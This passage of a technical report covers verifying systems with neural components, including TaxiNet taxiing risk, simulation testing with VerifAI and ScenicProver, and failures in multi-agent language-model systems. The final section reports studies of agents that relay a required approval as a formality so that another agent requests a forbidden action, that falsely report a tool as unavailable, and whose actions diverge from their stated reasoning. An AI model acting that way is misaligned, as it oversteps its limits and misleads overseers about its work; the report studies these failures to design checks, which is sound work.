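| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Turned right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet outputs "straight" 67.5 percent of the time, "turned left" 30.4 percent and "turned right" 2.1 percent. A second matrix gives the corresponding probabilities for position, which is divided into five intervals across the taxiway.

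These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. If the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, the error probabilities and the controller's rules give a 61 percent chance that it goes straight, a 27 percent chance that it steers right and a 12 percent chance that it steers left. The same calculation applies from each new state, and the PRISM model checker adds up the probabilities of all sequences that break a limit.

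Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that runs while the network operates. It looks for patterns in the network's internal values that, in 5,554 other pictures, always accompanied an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When the check finds such a pattern, the system discards the picture and takes another. The system stops if the check fails ten times in a row. The check discarded 17.9 percent of the pictures. On the rest, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 percent for heading and from 62 to 66 percent for position.

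The study plots the resulting risks as curves. The figures below are calculated from its published probabilities, for an aircraft that starts in the centre, heading straight. The figures in the rows with the check exclude the small chance that the system stops.

| Moves | Check | Leaves the taxiway | Turns past 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | No | 7.9% | 9.6% |
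| 10 | Yes | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The check improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but roughly halves the risk, because it removes many of the errors that matter most. For example, when the aircraft has turned right, the share of reports that it has turned left falls from 10.7 to 4.8 percent.

A risk of nearly 18 percent within ten moves would be unacceptable in a real aircraft, but it does not translate directly into a rate per minute. The model is coarse, and a single wrong command can shift the aircraft into the next interval, which is 3.2 metres wide on average. The result is more useful for comparing two versions of the network or the controller than for predicting accidents.

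The probabilities are also estimates. None of the 2,101 pictures with a left turn produced a report of a right turn, so the model sets that probability to zero. By the formula used for the warehouse robot's runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate confidence intervals for the system's risk, but it could not analyze runs longer than three moves within a two-hour limit. PRISM analyzed a run about ten times as long in less than 0.1 seconds.

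### Small error rates over many steps

A network with a far lower error rate than TaxiNet's can still fail often, because it has so many opportunities. If each step carries a 0.1 percent chance of a dangerous error and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000  =  0.63
```

At ten pictures a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

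Real errors are often correlated, because consecutive pictures show almost the same scene in the same light. If the average rate is still 0.1 percent but the errors always come in runs of 50, a run starts about once in 50,000 steps.

| Event within 1,000 steps | Independent errors | Errors in runs of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 63% | About 2% |
| At least three errors in a row | About 1 in a million | About 2% |

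Assuming independence here overstates the chance of seeing any error but understates the chance of three in a row by a factor of about 20,000. The first row matters if a single wrong estimate can make the system unsafe, and the second matters if only a run of errors can. Developers need recordings of continuous drives to tell the two patterns apart.

The TaxiNet model makes the doubtful assumption that pictures are independent once the aircraft's position and heading are known. Under that assumption, the probability that ten pictures in a row fail the check is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first failure, the next nine pictures would probably fail too, and the aircraft would stop much more often than the model predicts.

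Watson and colleagues partly address this problem by building a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition. They also prove rules that bound the risk when light and dark periods follow each other in an unknown order. This accounts for errors that increase together in the dark. Within each condition, though, the model still treats the error on one picture as independent of the error on the previous one.

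### Learning a component's states from outside

A Markov chain of this kind treats the network as having no memory. Other components respond differently to the same input depending on earlier inputs, and an integrator may not have their code. Automata learning builds a model of such a component by sending it sequences of inputs and recording its outputs.

Suppose a warning lamp receives the messages "fault" and "clear". The learning program sends "fault", which turns the lamp on, and then "clear", which turns it off. It builds a model with two states, on and off. It then sends "fault" twice before "clear", and the lamp stays on. This contradicts the model, so the program adds a third state in which the lamp is locked on. It keeps testing and revising the model until it finds no more contradictions.

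Fujinami, Waga and colleagues (2025), in *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)*, adapt automata learning for integrators who assemble parts from several suppliers. Learning each component separately can save a lot of work. For example, three components with 10, 20 and 30 states have 60 states in total, but up to 6,000 combinations when they run together.

Components often have functions that a particular system never uses. Fujinami and colleagues therefore combine the models learned so far and work out which inputs each component can receive. If the component before the lamp never sends "fault" twice in a row, the learning program can ignore the locked state. In one of their test systems, a component supports many modes of a communication protocol, but the system uses only one.

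The method requires a small set of possible inputs and outputs, so it could not learn TaxiNet's response to every image. It suits a planner that receives one of a few object classes and returns one of a few commands. Even then, the learned model may still be wrong even if it passes many tests, because no finite set of tests can rule out a hidden state that only a longer input sequence would reveal. An integrator can check the model against a contract, but a proof about the model applies to the real component only where the two behave alike.

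### When a component changes

Developers retrain networks to correct errors or to add new conditions. After a change, the integrator has to know which evidence still applies, and that depends on whether the network or the controller changed.

| Evidence | After retraining the network | After changing the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a set of inputs | Repeat the proof | Keep it, but check that the property is still sufficient |
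| Perception contract | Keep the contract and test the new network | Derive the contract again |
| Confusion matrix and Markov chain | Measure the errors again and recalculate the risk | Keep the matrix and recalculate the risk |
| Learned automaton of the changed component | Learn or test it again | Learn or test it again |

The table assumes that the outputs keep their meaning and that the test pictures still represent the conditions of use. If a retrained detector begins to send "fault" twice in a row, the lamp can enter the locked state that the learning program ignored. The integrator would then have to update the lamp's pruned automaton, even though the lamp had not changed.

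Verification may let developers reuse some evidence about an old network when they replace it with a new one. Cordeiro and colleagues list equivalence, where two networks give similar outputs for the same input, among the properties that verifiers can check. Suppose the old network's estimate is always within 1 metre of the truth for a set of inputs, and the contract allows 1.5 metres. If a verifier proves that the new network differs from the old one by at most 0.3 metres on that set, the new network's error there is at most 1.3 metres. The first version of VNN-LIB cannot express this comparison directly because it involves two networks, but the second can.

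A component that keeps learning in operation is harder to check because its network changes after it is tested. In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed verifying such components while they run and checking fixed ones once, during design. The verifier would have to finish before the next update takes effect, which limits how large the network can be or how often it can change.

Another approach is to write limits on learning into the contract. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) studies a swarm that learns at three speeds. Each drone adjusts its own network every 10 to 100 milliseconds, a coordinator updates every 1 to 10 seconds, and a third level changes the overall strategy more slowly. The networks that supply the coordinator's inputs may therefore change 10 to 1,000 times between its updates.

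The contracts limit how much each level may change in one update, but small changes can still accumulate. If an estimate shifted by 1 millimetre in the same direction at every update, with ten updates a second, it would move 36 metres in an hour. Bychkov therefore also assumes a mechanism that pulls the drones' parameters back so that they cannot grow without limit. A separate contract requires the safety-related outputs for dangerous inputs to stay exactly as they were before learning began.

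Bychkov proves that the swarm's total error stays bounded under these and other conditions. The evidence so far consists of the proofs and numerical examples for swarms of 10 to 100 drones. An engineer would still have to show that real networks satisfy the conditions, including that no update changes the response to any dangerous input. For drones that navigate by camera, showing this again requires defining a set of images.

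## Integrating the system in simulation

A simulator can generate the image a camera would see from any position, so engineers can test a network without first defining its set of images. They can also connect the network to models of the other components, so that each error affects the next image, as it would in the built system. The results apply only to the situations the engineers simulate, and only as far as the simulator resembles the real world.

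### Turning an architecture model into a simulation

An AADL model describes a system's software, ports and timing, but not the physics of the aircraft or car. Engineers usually model the physics in other tools, which use different file formats. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for connecting such models. A tool exports its model as a Functional Mock-up Unit, an archive containing an executable program and a file listing the program's inputs and outputs.

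Several units can then run together in a co-simulation. Each unit calculates its own behaviour for a short time step, then exchanges values with the others and continues. A program called the master algorithm sets the timing and order of the exchanges.

Hugues, Gauthier and Faudou (2018), in *Integrating AADL and FMI to Extend Virtual Integration Capability*, build such a simulation around an AADL model. For the taxiing system, their method would work like this:

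1. An engineer exports a model of the aircraft's motion as a unit. Its input is the steering angle, and its outputs are the position and heading.
2. A translator reads the list of inputs and outputs and creates an AADL device with the same ports. Devices in AADL represent hardware such as sensors.
3. The engineer connects the device to the perception component and the controller.
4. A code generator called Ocarina turns the AADL model into C code for the tasks and connections. The engineer links this code to the unit.
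5. Whenever a task reads the device, the unit calculates the aircraft's motion up to that moment.

The periods and priorities in the AADL model determine when each task runs, so they serve as the master algorithm. The simulation therefore includes the delays that the architecture causes.

The time step can add its own error. Suppose the aircraft drifts sideways at 1 metre per second and the units exchange values every 0.5 seconds. The controller's information can then be wrong by half a metre, even if the real sensor would update 100 times a second. Shorter steps reduce this error but slow the simulation down.

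Hugues and colleagues tried the method on a lunar lander and on a flight control system with 11 periodic tasks and three units that modelled the engine, the elevator and the aircraft's motion. Both simulations behaved consistently with earlier ones built in other tools. Neither system had a learned component. The ports in their mapping carry real numbers, integers and true-or-false values, which is enough for a stand-in that outputs a position and a heading. TaxiNet itself takes whole pictures as input, which another component has to generate. The experiments below therefore connect networks to sources of pictures in other ways.

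### Ideal, worst-case and trained stand-ins

Early in a project, the network may not exist yet. Later, it may be too slow to run in every simulation. Engineers can replace it with one of three kinds of stand-in:

| Stand-in | What it reports | If the system stays safe | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true value | The network's errors could still cause a failure | The fault lies outside the network |
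| Worst-case | The most harmful value allowed | The real network is safe here too, if it stays within the same limits | The real network may never make this error |
| Trained | The output of a simpler function fitted to the network's answers | The real network is probably safe here | The real network may fail here, so engineers should run it |

The first two require knowing only the network's interface and perhaps its contract. Ideal stand-ins cannot expose a component that fails only when its neighbouring components are imperfect, a weakness that Damera and colleagues proved for the warehouse robot.

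A trained stand-in needs a network to imitate. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) built a stand-in for each of two image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3. They generated pictures of a car on a desert road and described each picture by three numbers: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They recorded whether each network recognised the car in 1,000 of these pictures, then interpolated between the results to get a simpler function that predicted the network's answer from the three numbers alone.

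On 300 further pictures, it disagreed with AlexNet 8.7 percent of the time and with Inception-v3 17.3 percent of the time. It is too inaccurate to replace either network in a safety test, but it can show where errors are likely. It showed that AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and miss those in the middle of the road. The sampling also found a picture that Inception-v3 got wrong although it got similar ones right. Coarser sampling could easily have missed that error.

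### Searching only where the network's errors matter

Falsification is a directed search for a simulated situation in which the system breaks its requirement. A camera makes the search space very large, because a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. Dreossi and colleagues use stand-ins for the network to find the situations where its answer affects whether the system meets the requirement, and then search only those.

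Their main example is a car that brakes automatically for a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, an image network has to recognise the vehicle so that the braking system can go into warning mode. The car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres away, and it must not hit the vehicle. The method has five steps:

1. Simulate many combinations of speed and distance with a stand-in that always recognises the vehicle. Any crash is a fault in the rest of the system.
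2. Repeat the simulations with a stand-in that never recognises it.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 but end in a crash in step 2. Dreossi and colleagues call this set the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for pictures at those distances that the real network gets wrong.
5. Run the whole system with the real network on those pictures.

The last step is necessary because a wrong answer doesn't always cause a crash. Each run receives a robustness score, which is positive if the car meets the requirement and negative if it does not. The table gives the published results for AlexNet:

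| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | Safe |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | Safe |

To check that the network's errors caused the crashes, Dreossi and colleagues moved the vehicle from the middle of the road to one side, where AlexNet recognised it, and kept the speed and distance the same. The score rose from −23.86 to 9.09 at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, and from −24.38 to 12.41 at 31 miles per hour and 56 metres. Inception-v3's isolated error made no difference, because it occurred at 4.88 metres, where the braking system uses only the radar.

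In a second example, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. This time the researchers searched for the network's errors directly, without the two stand-ins. The network scored 95 percent on its validation pictures, but most of the errors they found and then simulated led to a collision.

A search that finds no crash does not prove that the system is safe. Step 2 also assumes that a network that is always wrong is at least as dangerous as one that is sometimes wrong. That is reasonable for a braking system that needs a warning, but not for every system. In the Tempe crash, the predictor discarded the woman's tracking history each time the system reclassified her. Had the system kept one wrong label throughout, it would have kept the history, so a test using an always-wrong stand-in could have missed that fault. A worst-case stand-in for such a system would have to be able to change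 its answer at any moment.

### The Boeing taxiing system in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VERIFAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to search for failures in TaxiNet itself. This toolkit generates test situations, runs them in a simulator and uses the results to guide the next tests. The flight simulator X-Plane drew the images and calculated the aircraft's motion.

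The researchers described the test situations in Scenic, a programming language in which a scene can contain random values:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6:00 to 18:00 |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of cases, otherwise 25 to 100 percent |
| Starting point | Up to 8 m from the centre line and 2,000 m along the runway |
| Starting direction | Up to 30 degrees from the line |

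Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Because many runs started further away, the test required the aircraft to come within that distance in the first ten seconds and stay there. The 1.5-metre limit is much stricter than the 8-metre limit that Păsăreanu and colleagues used.

In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2 percent of the time and left the runway 9.1 percent of the time. These are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing, since an aircraft rarely starts 8 metres from the line and pointing 30 degrees away from it. The runs were more useful for finding causes. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness score against each condition and found several patterns:

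- TaxiNet did consistently badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- Around 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings, the aircraft veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons, the results varied sharply from one time to another.

The third pattern was surprising because the pictures were bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. To isolate the cause, they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, which would be impossible in a test flight, and the variation disappeared.

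They also repeated the failed runs with an ideal stand-in for the network. Every run now met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. Păsăreanu and colleagues got a similar result for the controller when they checked a much simpler model with perfect estimates.

The researchers at Berkeley found these weaknesses without being told which pictures Boeing had used for training. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from that copy.

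The team then trained new versions on pictures generated from the Scenic program, keeping the number of pictures the same:

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on randomly chosen situations | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread situations | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra weight on the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

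The first two retrained versions no longer depended on the time of day but still failed at the intersection. The last version rarely left the runway there, though it usually strayed several metres from the line. It also did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway, probably because it was trained on fewer pictures taken there.

Training a network further on examples of a known failure can also make it worse. When the researchers continued training the 82 percent version with 20 percent more pictures, all from around the intersection, its score fell to 73 percent. Adding the same number of general pictures instead raised it to 85 percent. An integrator who receives a network retrained to fix a failure should therefore repeat the whole set of tests, including situations that the old version handled well.

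VerifAI can also search for failures more efficiently than random sampling. One of its methods, cross-entropy sampling, gradually chooses more situations like those that have already caused failures. It had no information about the airport's layout, but after about 1,200 runs with the 82 percent version, it was placing the aircraft near the intersection, between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, 79 percent of the time.

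The new versions did perform better in the simulator, but the researchers trained and tested them on the same range of situations. They did not test the new versions on another runway or with real photographs. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14 percent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet as a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

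Testing a whole system makes no use of what engineers already know about individual components, and a change to any component can invalidate all the earlier runs. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) extends Scenic so that engineers can collect evidence about each component separately and combine it.

A component in ScenicProver has typed inputs and outputs for its connections to other components. It also has typed sensor values, which it reads from the surroundings, and typed actions, which affect them. The inside can be readable code or a black box. A simplified component and its contract might look like this:

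```
component SafetyFilter:
    inputs:     dist: float, throttle: float
    outputs:    safe_throttle: float

contract BrakeWhenClose:
    guarantees: always (dist <= danger_distance
                        implies safe_throttle == -1)
```

A throttle value of −1 means full braking. As in the ROS 2 library, the types carry no units.

Engineers can test a contract in simulation, prove it with Lean 4 (a program that checks mathematical proofs), or assume it, for example because a sensor's manufacturer guarantees it. They can also attach a probability to an assumption. ScenicProver then combines the contracts using Pacti, the tool that also computes quotients, and prints a tree showing which tests, proofs and assumptions support the final result.

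A test produces a lower bound on how often a contract holds, and a confidence level for that bound. "At least 95 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence" means that the contract holds in at least 95 percent of simulated runs, according to a method whose bounds are correct at least 99.9 percent of the time. The 95 percent refers to whole runs, so a perception component that makes one excessive error in a 30-second run fails that run, however many correct estimates it gave.

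To combine two contracts with probabilities p1 and p2, ScenicProver adds up the possible failures:

```
P(both hold)  ≥  1 − (1 − p1) − (1 − p2)  =  p1 + p2 − 1
```

If p1 is 0.99 and p2 is 0.95, then in 1,000 runs the first contract fails at most 10 times on average and the second at most 50 times. At most 60 runs on average therefore contain a failure, so both contracts hold with a probability of at least 0.94. This bound holds even in the worst case, when the two contracts never fail in the same run, so engineers do not have to know how the failures are related. If the failures were independent, the bound would be only slightly higher, at 0.9405.

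The bound weakens as the number of components grows. Ten contracts that each hold with 99 percent probability give a bound of 90 percent, and a hundred give a bound of zero. The probabilities being combined must also refer to the same set of runs, so a perception result from daytime simulations cannot be combined with a braking result from night-time ones. This limits how much evidence can be reused after a change. A new controller, for example, may take the car to positions where the road looks different in the camera image, and strictly, the old perception result then applies to runs that no longer occur.

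This rule partly meets the request by Pinto and colleagues for contracts that can include a statement such as "with a probability of 99 percent". Existing theory on stochastic, or probabilistic, contracts makes the probability part of the contract itself. Vin and colleagues say this work is mathematically similar to theirs but mostly abstract, without methods for obtaining the probabilities from a particular system.

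### A braking system with three sensors

Vin and colleagues tried ScenicProver on a simulated car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. Three sensors estimate the distance. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. The perception system reports the median of the three estimates.

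If two of the three values are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median must be too. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the radar reports 19.95, the laser reports 20.08 and the camera reports 35. The median is 20.08 because the camera's value is above the other two. If the camera's value were far too low instead, the median would be 19.95, which is also within 0.1 metres of the truth.

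Both guarantees apply in about 35 percent of the cases. The proof covers these, so ScenicProver counts them as successes without simulating them and spends all the testing time on the rest. The researchers also proved that the safety filter brakes when the reported distance is too short. They assumed the speedometer is exact and full braking slows the car as expected with at least 99 percent probability.

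The table compares 480 minutes of testing with and without the sensor guarantees. It leaves out runs that the tool rejected.

| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cases simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Cases counted as successes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed lower bound for braking | 99% | 99% |
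| **Lower bound for the car** | **91.55%** | **94.59%** |

The last row follows from the addition rule; for instance, 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459. Vin and colleagues report that the version with sensor guarantees gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the other version did after eight hours.

The paper describes the left-hand column as testing the whole system, but the simulations in it checked only the perception contract, and the tool then added the same assumption about braking. In these simulations, an estimate that is wrong by 0.2 metres counts as a failure even if the car stops in time. A test that checked only whether the car kept its distance might well have produced a figure higher than 91.55 percent.

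If the sensors keep their guarantees in the simulator, the covered cases should also succeed when the tool simulates them. Skipping them would then save time and narrow the margin of error without changing the average success rate, but that rate rose from 93.9 to 96.4 percent. Given the 5.4 percent failure rate in the uncovered cases, the left-hand column should show about 126 failures, but the published count is 220. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes break the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. In the first case, most of the gain comes from the assumption, and the bound of 94.59 percent applies to a car with better sensors than the simulated car has.

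A second study avoids the problem with the comparison because its baseline simulated the whole system. A drone had to fly along a wall without coming within 1 metre of the wall or the floor. The guarantees, which depended on good satellite reception and limited wind, covered 53 percent of cases. After eight hours, the lower bound was 99.81 percent with the guarantees and 99.61 percent without them, at 99.9 percent confidence. Neither set of runs contained a failure, so the difference comes entirely from the number of cases ScenicProver could count, which was 3,718 with the guarantees and 1,752 without them. The formula for the warehouse robot's runs gives the same two bounds if 0.001 replaces 0.05.

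Writing the proofs for the braking study by hand took significant time. For the drone, Vin and colleagues had the programming assistant Claude Code write the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement to prove from the contract, and Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the assistant cannot cause a false statement to be accepted. The engineers still have to write a contract that describes what they need.

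The braking study's combined confidence of 99.8 percent is based on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent, so an error in one bound does not make an error in another more likely. The assumption matters very little with two pieces at 99.9 percent each, because adding up the possible errors without it also gives 99.8 percent. A problem that affects all the evidence at once, such as an unrealistic simulator, is a bigger concern, and the confidence level does not account for it.

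Neither study used a trained network. The braking study simulated its camera by adding a small amount of random noise to the true distance, so shadows and runway intersections could not cause errors as they did in TaxiNet. Replacing the simulated camera with a real network and realistic images would probably make each simulation slower and the errors less regular.

Vin and colleagues state that their test results hold for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Part of that gap is the difference in how often each situation occurs. The 35 percent share depends on how often the Scenic program generates clear weather and wide cars. If a snowy winter reduced that share to 10 percent and the uncovered cases still failed 5.4 percent of the time, the perception system's expected failure rate would rise from 3.5 to 4.9 percent without any change to its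 components.

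## Systems built from language-model agents

In an agent system, language models keep working while the system runs, whereas in the warehouse experiment a language model only chose the robot's controller. An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as searching a database, editing a file or writing to another agent. Developers often give several agents different roles and let them pass work to each other in ordinary sentences.

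An architecture model can show each agent as a component with ports, but the port types reveal very little about the messages. Any sentence has the right type for a text field called `instructions`, so a message can match its schema, the formal description of its fields, and still omit part of the task, distort it or lead the receiver to misread it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives an example of distortion in which one agent notices that a required approval is missing. The hand-off to the next agent describes the approval as a formality that should not delay the deadline, and the next agent requests the forbidden action.

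Software can check the format of a message after the model writes it, and ask the model to try again if the format is wrong. According to *Lean4Agent* (2026), advanced models now seldom make structural mistakes, so these checks catch fewer errors than they used to. The harder errors are in the content of the messages.

### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a company gives three agents this task:

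> Write a program that deletes customer accounts with no log-in for two years. Keep any account with an unpaid balance.

The planner sends the coder this message:

```
{ "task":          "Delete inactive customer accounts",
  "inactive_days": 730,
  "language":      "Python" }
```

The message fits its schema but leaves out the rule about unpaid balances. The word "inactive" is also ambiguous, and the coder might take it to mean that a customer has bought nothing for two years. If the reviewer sees only the program and the planner's message, it will find them consistent and approve the program.

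| Check | What it compares | Faults it can detect here |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Each message with its schema | `inactive_days` is missing or contains the words "two years" |
| Protocol check | The order of messages with the agreed order | The coder deploys the program without a review, or the coder and reviewer wait for each other for ever |
| Contract on meaning | The program's behaviour with the company's request | The program deletes accounts with unpaid balances, or counts customers who log in but buy nothing as inactive |

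Adding a required field called `exceptions` would make the planner write something there, but "none" is valid text. A contract on meaning has to refer to the original request. In this case, engineers can write much of it as test accounts:

| Last log-in | Last purchase | Amount owed | The program must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 days ago | 900 days ago | 0 | Delete the account |
| 800 days ago | 900 days ago | 40 | Keep it |
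| 100 days ago | 900 days ago | 0 | Keep it |

A program that follows the coder's reading of the message fails the second and third tests. Someone who read the company's request has to write the tests, because a planner that omitted the unpaid balances would probably omit them from its tests too. Checking is also easier here because engineers can run the program. If the agents were summarising a legal dispute, a person or another model would have to judge whether the summary satisfied its contract.

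### Failures in recorded runs

The best-known study of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Its final version covers 1,642 traces, or complete records of runs, from seven agent frameworks. Expert annotators first read traces without fixed categories and grouped the problems they found. They then labelled the same traces independently and refined the definitions until they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. To label traces on a larger scale, the researchers used a language model that they had compared with the human annotators.

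The study lists 14 failure modes in three categories. About 44 percent of the failures belong to system design, 32 percent arise between agents and 24 percent concern checking the result. In an earlier version of the study, with about 200 traces, the share arising between agents was 36.94 percent, and later papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quote that figure.

The 32 percent is only a rough measure of interface failures. Its largest part, 13.2 percentage points, covers cases where an agent's actions do not match its stated reasoning, which can happen inside a single agent. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3 points. But some of the design failures, such as losing the conversation history, can involve what one component passes to another. Cemri and colleagues conclude that standard message formats are often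 not enough to prevent the failures between agents.

Newer models still lose information at hand-offs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator agent divides the work of building software among sub-agents. Most lost context is hard to measure, so the study checks whether the orchestrator passed on the field names that the finished software had to use. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), it knew a name but never passed it on. This is a lower bound, because a name that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code counts as a different error. Two strong models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each lost names in 4 of 18 builds. The losses were concentrated in a compliance-review task, where builds with a loss scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

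The architecture also affects which failures occur. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied Cemri's categories to failed runs of agents that can consult a stronger model. On software repair tasks, agents often ignored the advice when they did not decide for themselves when to consult the stronger model. This was less common in a customer-service benchmark.

In a larger study, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined agents that act for different people or companies and keep their files separate. They analysed more than 2,500 runs with models including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, and identified 20 failure modes. They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched pages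 with a script. The whole team can come to accept such a false report, so that no agent tries again.

The study's setting differs too much from Cemri's for its results to update the 32 percent figure. For integrators, it mainly implies that a receiving agent will probably not catch a plausible wrong message by itself, so the system has to be designed with a check for such messages.

### Checking the workflow before it runs

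Some hand-off failures are ordinary software errors. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user's report about an agent that received no task. The software had added the user's message to the chat history only after processing the hand-off. Finding this kind of fault doesn't require understanding the model, because the fault lies in the order of events.

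*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks the order of steps before a system runs. The tool reads an agent program written in one of four common frameworks and extracts a graph of its steps and the possible moves between them. It looks for dead ends, for exits that no path reaches and for steps that can never reach an exit. In the paper's example, an email agent handles urgent and normal messages separately, and on the normal path the developer forgot to connect drafting a reply to sending it. The tool prints the path from the start to the step where the email gets stuck. A check on the running system would find this error only when a normal-priority email arrived.

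The tool can also check rules about the order of steps, such as "a person reviews each draft before the agent writes another". It tracks the current step and whether a draft is waiting for review, and searches every combination the graph allows. A 12-step workflow and a rule with two states give at most 24 combinations.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with typical mistakes included. It found structural defects in five and found that ten had no human approval step, though some of those ten may not need one. It also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. These results show that the tool detects such defects, but not how common they are in real systems. The tool treats every branch as possible, so it can raise false alarms, and the study did not measure how often this happens. For one framework, it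 recognises a human approval step only by the word "human" in the step's name, and treats any other step as a language model. The models' output still has to be checked at run time.

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prevent some faults by generating the agents' communication code. A developer writes one description of the whole workflow, including who sends what to whom and which agent decides each branch. Their tool, ZipperGen, checks the message types and derives a separate program for each agent. The researchers proved that these programs cannot deadlock (wait for each other forever) and checked the proofs with a proof assistant.

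In one ZipperGen example, a planner decides whether a person should review its plan. If so, it sends the plan to the reviewer and then, without waiting, to an executor. An orchestrator needs both the critique and the result. If it processed whichever message arrived first, it could take the result before the critique and get stuck. ZipperGen therefore adds a message in which the planner tells the orchestrator whether to expect a critique.

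The proof treats each call to a language model as a black box and assumes that it returns values of the declared types. The actual types and quality of the values become clear only at run time. The proof also does not establish that the workflow is sensible. In the example, the executor may carry out the plan while the reviewer is still reading it, so the review cannot stop a harmful plan. A developer who wants the review to do so has to put it before the execution step in the description, and ZipperGen then preserves that order. The evidence for the method consists of proofs and worked examples, with no comparison of failure rates.

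Other systems enforce a protocol while the agents run. *Concordat* (2026) changes what it offers the model at each turn. In the account-deletion task, for instance, such a system could hide the deployment tool from the coder until the reviewer had replied. This would guarantee that a reply arrived before deployment, but would not check its content.

Describing the system can itself be difficult. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) defines a notation for the text that each model call receives. The notation does not yet have a clean way to describe agents that run on separate clocks and change the same shared data. AGREE has a similar limit because it uses a single clock.

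### Predictions made from the design

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to predict a system's behaviour from its architecture. Their description of the architecture lists the agents' interfaces, who may write to whom, who decides, when agents act, how the system combines their answers, when it stops and what it does after an error. They wrote down predictions for five designs before running them. For example, they predicted that agents that must keep talking until they agree would become worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

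The designs were tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Every design used Claude Opus 4.6 in all roles and had the same tools and information. Three of the five predictions held. The differences between pairs of designs were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

This is an unusually direct test of predictions from an agent architecture, but the predictions concern the quality of forecasts, not which hand-offs will fail. No published study appears to have predicted integration failures from a model of an agent system and then counted how many occurred in the built system. The Army's shadow project planned such a comparison for conventional software but did not report how many of its findings were confirmed.

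### Contracts for agents

*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes contracts that limit an agent's cost and time and set criteria for success. The composition rules for AADL models also need a guarantee about each component's output. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes adapting such assume-guarantee contracts to language models as an open challenge, since the same input can produce different outputs.

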